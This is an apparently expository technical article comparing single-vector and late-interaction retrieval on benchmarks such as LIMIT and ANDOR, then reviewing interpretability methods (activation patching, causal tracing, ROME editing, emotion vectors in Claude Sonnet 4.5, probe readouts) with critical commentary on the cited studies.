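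This helps explain the scores on LIMIT, where a profile mentions 47 things besides the one in the query. S and colleagues compare the two methods in a simplified model in which every item has a random direction. With a single vector of 1,024 numbers, the right item contributes about 0.14 to the score. An irrelevant profile typically scores within 0.03 of zero, but the highest-scoring of 50,000 would reach about 0.13. With MaxSim and 128 numbers per item, the right item contributes 1, and the highest-scoring irrelevant profile reaches only about 0.4. Search with single vectors therefore gets harder as the collection grows. When the researchers added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, a single-vector model found about 20 percent fewer of the right abstracts in its first ten results.

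GTE-ModernColBERT's remaining errors on LIMIT came largely from items with similar names, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". When S and colleagues used only distinct single-token items, GTE-ModernColBERT put 97 percent of the right answers in the first two places, up from 27 percent in their test of the original dataset. The single-vector model improved only from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. Training on LIMIT made GTE-ModernColBERT's results perfect and hardly affected its ordinary web search. The same training cut the share of right answers in the single-vector model's first 100 web results from 63 to 38 percent.

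### What late interaction costs

GTE-ModernColBERT stores 128 numbers per token, so a 500-token passage takes 64,000. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model stores 1,024 for the whole passage. At two bytes per number, a million such passages take 128 gigabytes with late interaction and about 2 gigabytes with single vectors.

The difference in computation is larger. Scoring one passage against a 32-token query takes 32 × 500 × 128, or about 2 million, multiplications, compared with 1,024 for single vectors. The system also can't find the best documents with an ordinary nearest-neighbor index, because a document no longer corresponds to one point.

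Newer methods reduce the storage and computation that searching with token vectors requires. PLAID compresses the token vectors and speeds up the scoring. MUVERA converts each set of token vectors into one long vector whose inner products approximate MaxSim scores, so an ordinary index can do the search. But the vector length required to guarantee a small error *ε* grows exponentially with 1/*ε*².

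### Queries that one vector can't handle

Single vectors with five dimensions are enough in principle to solve LIMIT, so late interaction's success there doesn't prove that single vectors can't do the task. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proved that for some sets of texts, approximating MaxSim scores with single vectors takes exponentially many dimensions. But search only requires putting the documents in the right order, and Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, found that single vectors of modest size can do that in Jayaram's example. They also constructed another example in which even ranking the documents correctly takes exponentially many dimensions.

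In one construction, a document is a long list of yes-or-no values. A query has *m* conditions, and each condition accepts any of 4*m*² alternatives. A document is relevant if it satisfies at least one alternative in every condition, as when a shopper wants a jacket that is black or navy and also cotton or linen. Ranking all relevant documents above all others with a single vector per text takes at least 2ᶜᵐ dimensions for some constant *c* > 0. With late interaction, a constant multiple of *m*⁶ numbers per text is enough.

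The solution uses one query vector per condition and one document vector per value. In MaxSim, the maximum for a condition is above zero if the document matches any of its alternatives, and the sum increases with the number of conditions the document meets. With two conditions of 16 alternatives each, a condition adds 0.25 to the sum if the document meets it and zero otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues divide the sum by the number of conditions, so a relevant document, which meets both, scores 0.25 and any other scores at most 0.125.

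This result applies to a table that contains every possible document. Even with two conditions, a document in the proof has about 772 million values, so the table has 2 to the power of 772 million columns. A real collection contains a tiny fraction of these documents, and if each query has only a few relevant ones, the limit of 2*k* + 1 dimensions applies again. The proof also requires a perfect ranking, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether single vectors would still need exponentially many dimensions if a few mistakes were allowed.

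ANDOR is a collection of 50,000 invented products, built to test the same kind of query on real models. Each query names seven to nine required categories, such as color and material, and accepts several values in each. Many of the wrong products fail to match in only one category. One of the models tested, Jina Embeddings v4, can produce either a single vector or token vectors. After both outputs were trained jointly on ANDOR, the token vectors put about twice as many right answers in the first two places as the single vector did, and 62 percent more in the first 100.

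Both outputs come from one model with the same training, so this is a better comparison than one between unrelated models. But the token vectors contain more numbers in total, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of keeping them separate. Each test query has two right answers, so five dimensions would again be enough in principle. ANDOR therefore adds to the evidence that single vectors are harder to learn, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

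### Ordinary queries

On more typical search tasks, the advantage of late interaction is smaller and depends on the model. Wikum and colleagues trained three models on each of seven BEIR datasets and tested them on new queries. For a query with *k* relevant documents, they counted how many of them were in the first *k* results.

| Dataset | DistilBERT, one vector | GTE-ModernColBERT, late interaction | Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one vector |
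|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 18.0% | 28.5% | 36.3% |
| Medical questions | 15.4% | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Duplicate questions | 75.4% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| Related scientific papers | 8.0% | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| Scientific claims | 66.1% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| Covid-19 questions | 23.1% | 28.4% | 47.0% |
| Arguments | 14.2% | 14.2% | 20.3% |

Late interaction did better than the small single-vector model on five of the seven datasets, but the large single-vector model, Qwen3, did best on all seven. Qwen3 has four billion parameters, many times more than the other two models, and it also processed more of each document. For ordinary queries, a better language model can matter more than separate token vectors.

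Dimension does seem to matter when a query has many right answers. With fixed document vectors and the best query vectors they could find, Wikum and colleagues retrieved more than 95 percent of the relevant documents on 17 of 20 datasets. The clearest exception was the Covid-19 set, which has almost 500 relevant documents per query. There they retrieved 49 percent with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and 74 percent with Qwen3's 2,560. For trained models, *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that larger vectors bring steady but diminishing gains on tasks similar to the training data and worse results on some other tasks.

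Many search systems use single vectors to find perhaps 100 candidates and then rank those with a slower, more accurate model. One such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all 1,000 queries in the small version of LIMIT correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the queries and all 46 profiles in one prompt. But the second model can only rank the documents it receives, and on the full dataset, even the best single-vector model missed four fifths of the right answers in its first 100 results.

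## Where in a prompt a model keeps a concept

Late interaction can find a detail in a long document because it keeps a separate vector for each token. Researchers who study how language models work internally also examine individual token vectors, to find where a model keeps a concept such as a reviewer's opinion or the location of a building. They often say that a model "stores" the concept in a certain place, which can mean three different things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

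| Place | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | In training, the model learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle. | Changing these weights changes the fact in every wording and leaves other facts alone, and similar changes elsewhere work less well. |
| The vector at one token and layer | As the model reads a review, the vector at "great" contains the reviewer's approval. | A probe can read the approval from the vector, and replacing the vector changes the output. |
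| The key-value cache | A medical report names a patient in its first line, and the model writes the name again 400 tokens later. | Blocking or replacing the first line's keys and values changes the later output. |

The weights are the same for every prompt, while the token vectors and the cache are specific to one prompt. Anything a later token retrieves from the cache must have come from a vector at an earlier position. But the vector at the current token may lack information that the model can still retrieve from the cache, so a probe of that vector halfway through the medical report might not find the patient's name.

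### Activation patching

A probe shows that a vector contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests for use by replacing a vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, give the example of "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Suppose both continue with "Conclusion: This movie is", so that the next word reveals the model's judgment. The test then has three steps:

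1. Run the model on the "great" prompt and save its token vectors.
2. Run it on the "terrible" prompt, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the saved one. The model computes everything after that as usual.
3. Compare the model's scores for a positive and a negative next word.

Suppose the score for "good" minus the score for "bad" is 4 in the first prompt and −4 in the second. If a patch raises the second prompt's difference to 1, it has closed five eighths of the gap between the two prompts.

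Some results are the same whatever the model has learned. Patching the first three words does nothing, because the causal mask makes their vectors identical in both runs. Patching the adjective before the first layer always gives 4, because it turns the second prompt into the first. Patching the final token after the last layer also gives 4, because the output depends only on that vector. The informative results come from patching the layers and positions in between, which can show by which layer the sentiment has left the adjective and which tokens it has reached.

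A patch normally replaces everything in a vector. To test a single concept, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part that lies along one direction. If *h* is the current vector, *g* the saved one and *d* a direction of length one, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* + ((*g* − *h*)·*d*) *d*.

They trained the direction *d* on a few simple movie reviews so that patching along it would change the model's judgment as much as possible. On pairs of phrases from real reviews, patching along *d* in one layer reversed the judgment 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction.

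### Sentiment at commas and periods

Tigges and colleagues found that the final token gets a review's sentiment directly from words like "great", but that sentiment also collects at tokens that express none, such as commas, periods and some nouns. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copied sentiment from a review's adjective and verb to a later occurrence of the word "movie", and the final token then read from all three words.

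Their main test used stories about two people with opposite tastes. In a typical story, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the researchers compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They then replaced values in the model's attention heads with values from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have paid less attention to the altered tokens.

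| Values replaced in Pythia-2.8B | Drop in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase ("John loves parties,"), including the comma | 75% |
| The words before the comma | 38% |
| The comma | 37% |

So the commas mattered about as much as the words before them. The patches changed the values that later tokens read, so this is evidence about the key-value cache. A complete reversal would be a drop of about 200 percent, so the model must also have used other tokens. Each sentence in these stories later restates the preference, which probably explains part of the remainder.

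Punctuation mattered more, relative to the phrases before it, when the preference was farther from the end of the prompt. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a period, added irrelevant text after it, such as a description of a red hat, and compared the effect of patching the periods with that of patching the phrases before them. The ratio of the periods' effect to the phrases' effect was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The ratio would also rise if the phrases mattered less, so these figures do not show that the periods' effect grew.

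The researchers also tested real movie reviews. They kept only reviews with a comma that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100 percent.

| Change to the vectors | Accuracy | Drop in the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction from every token | 62% | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction from commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's vector with the average comma vector | 81% | 17% |

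Removing random directions from every token changed the results by less than 1 percent. Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas account for nearly half of what the sentiment direction contributes, because removing it there lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 when it was removed from every token. Measured by the score difference, the commas' share is only about a quarter (18 of 71). By either measure, much of the sentiment stays at other tokens, so the commas are at most a partial bottleneck.

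### Punctuation in other models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. They trained three small models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test whether punctuation was necessary in a layer, they set the vectors of all periods and question marks there to zero and checked whether the model began to fail. To test whether it was sufficient, they zeroed everything else in the layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

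In another test, they replaced the vector at the first period with one from a different prompt. For example, they moved the vector at the period after "Ben is purple" into a prompt that began "Dave is nice", then asked the model whether Ben was purple.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is necessary and sufficient | Effect of replacing the first period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 5 of 12 | Strongest at layer 4 |
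| DeepSeek (1.3 billion) | Only the first | Expected answers rise from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fall back |
| Gemma (2 billion) | None | Negligible |

The results from zeroing are hard to interpret. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. But the question mark is the last token of the prompt, where a decoder-only model normally produces its answer, so the result would be the same even if nothing special happened at punctuation. Zeroing a vector can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the text, as Sun and colleagues found with the very large values that occur at some tokens, including periods.

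Replacing the periods gives better evidence, because it moves specific information. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the words of the first sentence worked in early layers and stopped working at about the layer where replacing the period worked best. We would expect this if attention had moved the sentence's content to its period by then.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because it accepts longer texts than GPT-2 or because it was trained on a larger model's outputs. With one model of each kind, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Tigges and colleagues found the effect in a model larger than any of these three. Because models differ, finding out whether a new one gathers information at punctuation requires testing it.

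### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A reviewer's opinion usually stays the same throughout a short review, but the emotions in a conversation change with the speaker and the subject. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts. They did not address whether the model feels anything.

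Researchers had a model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all the stories for one emotion. They subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector for that emotion. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varied most. The overlap between an emotion's vector and a token's vector measures how active the emotion is at that token.

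The emotion vectors came from averages over whole stories, but they were most active where a story showed or implied the emotion. They generally tracked the emotion most relevant to the current and upcoming words. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", then described plans for an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differed between the versions mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the difference persisted through the party description and became very pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

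Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion and the reply's should differ. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the model replies with concern. Emotion activity at a period near the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with activity at the colon (*r* = 0.11). Activity at the colon predicted average activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply much better than activity at the period did (*r* = 0.87 against 0.59).

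This is strong evidence that the reply's emotional tone is already present at the colon. The size of the gap is less informative, because the researchers chose prompts in which the user's emotion was a poor predictor of the reply's tone. The period also comes before the user's closing question, "What do you think?", and the word "Assistant", so the causal mask prevents its vector from using either.

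The same emotion can also have different directions at different positions. In dialogues, the vector for the current speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to the vector for the same emotion in the other speaker. Neither vector was specific to the user or the assistant. For example, the vector for an angry user during the user's turn closely resembled the one for an angry assistant during the assistant's turn. A probe for the current speaker's anger could therefore miss the user's anger once the assistant begins to reply.

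Other results suggest that the model retrieves emotions when they become relevant. In 16 short texts, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the "calm" vector was inactive at that word in early layers and active in later ones. The word itself expresses no emotion, so the information must have come from earlier tokens.

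The researchers then looked for an emotional state that persists at every token, even when it has no bearing on the current words. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 76 percent of cases when the character hid it and 39 percent when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the probe was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data.

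They suggest that a persistent state, if there is one, may be nonlinear or may exist only in the cached keys and values, where attention can retrieve it. Their experiments did not test the second possibility. A test could replace the keys and values of the passage that establishes a character's emotion, then check whether the character's later words change.

### Pointers to earlier tokens

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports direct interventions on this kind of retrieval with simpler information, using stories that connect characters, objects and states, such as a person, a cup and the coffee in it. According to the paper, the vector at "coffee" contains an address, which identifies the person and the cup, and a payload, which gives the drink's place in the order of the story. When the model reads a question about that person and cup, it builds a matching pointer.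 Attention compares this pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload whose address matches. A second retrieval then gets the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this by swapping the addresses and payloads of two drinks. They predicted that the model would then look up the other drink's token, and the results supported this. This is strong evidence for the cache because the researchers changed what was at the earlier tokens and observed the effect on a later answer.

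Models can find the right token in more than one way. Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie and Tom loves jam, then asks what Tom loves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three methods of retrieval:

- by position, where the model looks for the second pair
- by word, where it looks for the pair that contains "Tom"
- by a direct pointer to "jam"

The vector that holds the direct pointer contains a way to find the word "jam", but not the word itself. Patching this vector into another prompt can make the model answer "jam", but only if "jam" appears in that prompt. Testing only on prompts that include the word could therefore wrongly suggest that the vector contains it.

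### How a model recalls a fact

When a prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model has to get it from the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to study this. It is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
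2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector at one position and layer.

If *P*, *P*\* and *P*ᵣ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, *P* − *P*\* is the damage and *P*ᵣ − *P*\* is how much of it the restored vector repairs. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average damage was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 repaired 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring the output of feed-forward networks there repaired up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in late layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

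In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information gets from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention from the last position to selected tokens, a few layers at a time. For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject's name ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

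They also converted the vector at the last token of the name into the words it would predict. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 most likely words were associated with the subject on Wikipedia. They concluded that recall happens in three steps. Early feed-forward networks add many facts about the subject to the vector at the end of its name. The last position in the prompt then receives the relation, such as "is owned by". Finally, attention uses the relation to extract the right fact from the name's vector.

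On this account, the weights contain the connection between the company and its owner, the vector at the end of the company's name holds it during the run, and the last position reads it through cached keys and values. Connections between subjects and their attributes are also spread across the weights, since the attention heads that extract a fact often contain them too.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) shows that these locations depend on the model. Feed-forward networks matter most for recall in Llama models, but early attention layers matter most in Qwen models. The number of heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size did not consistently explain the difference.

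### What the last token of a name contains

Causal tracing and the account of Geva and colleagues both give the last token of a name a central role. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether that token's vector contains the whole name. They had a model write the name from only this vector and a trained instruction vector. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced 64 percent of names exactly, and 93 percent when it also had the original text.

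The model thus often relies on earlier tokens for the full name and uses the last token's vector to find it. Names that were frequent in training data were easier to recover from that vector alone, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. For random three-token sequences, recovery was only 9 percent, so the vector does not simply keep a copy of the preceding tokens.

Whether to use the vector of a name's last token or the average of all its token vectors depends on what one wants to recover. Averaging made the name itself easier to recover, but it made related facts harder to recover when Morand and colleagues trained a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's. This fits the idea that the model gathers facts about a subject at the end of its name, while the vectors of earlier tokens keep more information about its spelling.

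### Whether an edit shows where a fact is

Causal tracing identifies important vectors, so it can't show by itself which weights contain a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change facts by editing the weights of one feed-forward network. Their method, ROME, treats the network's output matrix *W* as a lookup table. If *k* is the network's internal vector at the end of "Space Needle" and *v* is an output that makes the model say "Paris", the simplest edit is

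*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, while vectors at right angles to *k* give the same output as before. ROME adds a correction, based on Wikipedia text, that reduces the edit's effect on other common inputs.

In a test of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a new fact, but doesn't establish that the old fact was stored there.

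*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers that tracing identifies, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

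ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of the variation for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

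One possible explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where vectors carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. They still credit tracing with identifying the last token of the subject as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

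Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the objection, with one partial exception. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 when the prompt used the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. All three prompts use the same weights, so either the model has several copies of the fact or tracing mainly measures how the model processes a particular sentence. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME and a related method often change answers that should stay the same, and says this is because tracing focuses too much on the subject.

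The exception comes from models that generate text by filling in masked words rather than writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that causal tracing predicted the best layers to edit almost perfectly in one such model, LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but only weakly in another, Dream (0.33). In both models, causal tracing agreed closely with two other methods of locating facts, so the weak result for Dream does not come from a quirk of that method.

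The same problem affects edits to a model's internal vectors. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in those heads.

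They then used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 heads now often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 were just as effective, though none had a high probe score. The trained edits were not entirely local, because their strength could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer. Even so, if several unrelated heads can produce the same change, success at one of them is little evidence that the model keeps the concept there.

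## How the choice of token changes what probes and steering find

Like a successful edit, a failed probe can be weak evidence about where a model keeps a concept, because a probe detects only what is in the vectors it is given. For a prompt of 500 tokens, researchers must choose one token's vector or decide how to combine all 500. The same choice affects steering, in which researchers change a model's output by adding a direction to its internal vectors, because they usually calculate that direction from such vectors.

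### Fitting at one token and scoring at another

Suppose researchers want a direction for positive sentiment. They collect positive and negative reviews, choose a layer, and use a readout *r* to reduce each review's token vectors to one vector. The simplest direction is the difference between the class averages:

*d* = (average of *r*(*x*) over positive reviews) − (average of *r*(*x*) over negative reviews).

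To use *d* as a probe, they reduce a new review *x* to one vector *r*(*x*) and calculate the score *d*·*r*(*x*), which should be higher for positive reviews. To steer, they add a multiple of *d* to the token vectors in that layer while the model writes.

A probe therefore uses a readout twice, once to fit the direction and once to score new texts. If the two readouts differ, the probe can miss information. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the adjective in a review has the vector (1, 0) if the review is positive and (−1, 0) if it is negative, while the final period has (0, 1) or (0, −1). A direction fitted at the period is (0, 2). It gives the period a score of 2 or −2 but the adjective a score of 0 in both cases, even though the adjective's vector also reveals the sentiment. A real example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose direction for an emotion in the current speaker is nearly at right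 angles to its direction for the same emotion in the other speaker.

### A benchmark of 19 readouts

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 readouts on 17 concepts, such as toxicity, academic tone and hedging (cautious wording like "may" and "perhaps"), using 37,693 passages, mostly of 300 to 500 tokens. For each concept, Agarwal trained and tested probes on about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it, holding out a different fifth for testing in each of five rounds.

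The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC over all 17 concepts for some of the readouts.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
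|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four segment averages | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Mean | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| One random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

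The best readout split a passage into four segments, averaged each one, and then averaged the four results. It beat the last token by only 0.016, and in Llama the last token did better than the plain mean. The average scores were close partly because most readouts scored above 0.9 on six easy concepts, including academic tone.

Agarwal reports a larger advantage on concepts of medium difficulty, where the best readout is said to beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for each concept and model. The detailed results do not support this range. These are some of them, for four of the six concepts that Agarwal puts in this group:

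| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean | Four segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| Frustration | Llama | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Frustration | Gemma | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | Llama | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | Gemma | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Conditional statements | Llama | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.492 |
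| Conditional statements | Gemma | 0.753 | 0.421 | 0.534 |

Only toxicity in Llama shows a gain within the reported range. For conditional statements, such as "if the bill passes", the last token did far better than either average, and the mean of the last four tokens did better still, scoring 0.748 in Llama and 0.811 in Gemma. So the choice of readout can matter a lot for a particular concept, but the best choice varies.

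### Scores below chance

The scores of 0.42 for conditional statements need an explanation, because a probe with no information should score about 0.5. Five other concepts, including hedging and causation, also score around 0.4 with most readouts. Agarwal concludes that the models do not represent these concepts in a usable form at the chosen layers.

The low scores may instead come from how the dataset was built. For these concepts, each passage without the concept is a rewrite of one with it, so the two have nearly the same vector but opposite labels. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe tends to give the test passage the training passage's label, which is wrong. If the test split pairs in this way, the low scores are weak evidence about what the models represent.

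Scores below chance also distort the rankings. The first token's vector contains nothing about the passage, so a probe that reads it can only guess. Yet its average rank among the 19 readouts is slightly better than the last token's (13.00 against 13.12), because a chance score of 0.5 ranks above a score such as 0.4 on the concepts where the other readouts do worse than guessing. The ranks are also weak evidence that the plain mean is better than the last token. In Agarwal's test, two average ranks must differ by at least 8.07 to be significantly different. The four-segment readout differs from the last token by 8.42, but the plain mean differs by only 6.15.

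The top score is not good evidence for averaging by segments, because the code probably does something different from the published formula. If the four segments have equal lengths, the average of their averages is exactly the plain mean. A passage of 301 tokens has segments of 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, so each token's weight is within about 3 percent of its weight in the plain mean. The two readouts should therefore give almost the same scores, but in Gemma they differ by 0.11 on conditional statements. The scores for "one random token" are also doubtful, because for most concepts in Llama they are within 0.005 of the mean's, and a single token's vector would be unlikely to come that close.

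### Readout, method and layer

Agarwal also compared four ways to calculate a direction. Subtracting the class averages gave an AUROC of 0.737 over all readouts, while RepE, a related method that normalizes the difference for each pair, gave 0.591. This gap of 0.147 is about nine times the gap between the best readout and the last token. Agarwal concludes that the method matters more than the readout.

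That comparison uses the best and worst methods, but the best readout and a common default. The best and worst readouts differ by 0.278, while the two best methods, class averages and logistic regression, differ by 0.006. A bad readout or a bad method can make a probe perform badly, but among reasonable choices, the readout matters at least as much as the method.

Agarwal tested three layers in each model and used the one where the plain mean did best. Choosing by a simple baseline avoids picking the layer where the winning method looks best, but it may have favored averages, because the last token's vector may be most informative in a different layer.

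As a check, Agarwal compared the scores at different layers of the same model. Across all 323 combinations of concept and readout, the rank correlation between two layers was always between 0.961 and 0.990. But scores vary much more between concepts than between readouts, so the high correlation mainly reflects that easy concepts are easy at every layer. If the scores for different concepts did not overlap, reversing the order of all 19 readouts on every concept would still give a correlation of 0.993. A better check would use the training data to choose the best layer for each readout separately.

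### A study in which the last token did better

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that developers had trained to follow instructions. They read a layer slightly before the middle of each model, which they had chosen in advance, and compared three procedures:

- **Last token:** fit the direction at the last token and score the last token.
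- **Max pooling:** use the same direction, but score every token and keep the highest score.
- **Mean pooling:** average the token vectors both to fit a new direction and to score.

The last two columns of the table show how much the AUROC differs from its value at the last token. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Max pooling | Mean pooling |
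|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But six of those eight comparisons were against max pooling, which applied a direction fitted at the last token to all the other tokens. As in the two-coordinate example, such a direction can miss a concept that the other tokens' vectors contain. Sadeghi and Becker point this out but did not test directions fitted on all tokens.

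Mean pooling is a fairer comparison because it had its own direction. The last token did clearly better than mean pooling only for truthfulness, in two of the three models. For sentiment, mean pooling did slightly better in every model.

The causal mask may explain why truthfulness differs from sentiment. The texts for truthfulness were questions with short answers, and the mean covered only the answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", nothing is false until the last word, so the vectors at the earlier words can't encode the error, and averaging dilutes the signal from the last word's vector. Sentiment usually runs through a whole review, which Sadeghi and Becker suggest is why averaging did no harm there.

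The study's reviews were also at most 120 words long, shorter than most of Agarwal's passages, so the last token had less text to summarize. The researchers confirmed their choice of layer by testing last-token probes at ten depths, so that choice may favor the last token, just as Agarwal's may favor the mean.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

Agarwal measured steering by adding each direction to the model and using a classifier to estimate how much of the output showed the concept. Most effects were close to zero, even for directions that detected the concept almost perfectly. For bureaucratic language in Llama, directions from the plain mean and from the mean of rescaled vectors both had an AUROC of 1.00. Adding the plain-mean direction lowered the share of bureaucratic tokens by 0.095, while adding the other raised it by 0.076.

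Agarwal attributes the gap between detection and steering to a fundamental limit in what the models represent. The experiment can't establish this, because it used only ten prompts for each concept, readout and steering strength, so the individual effects are noisy. Sadeghi and Becker tested the question more carefully. They studied directions of the form

*w* = (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹*d*,

rescaled to length one. *Σ* is the covariance matrix within each class, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a number that the researchers vary. When *λ* is very large, *w* points in the same direction as *d*. When it is small, *w* avoids coordinates that vary widely among texts of the same class.

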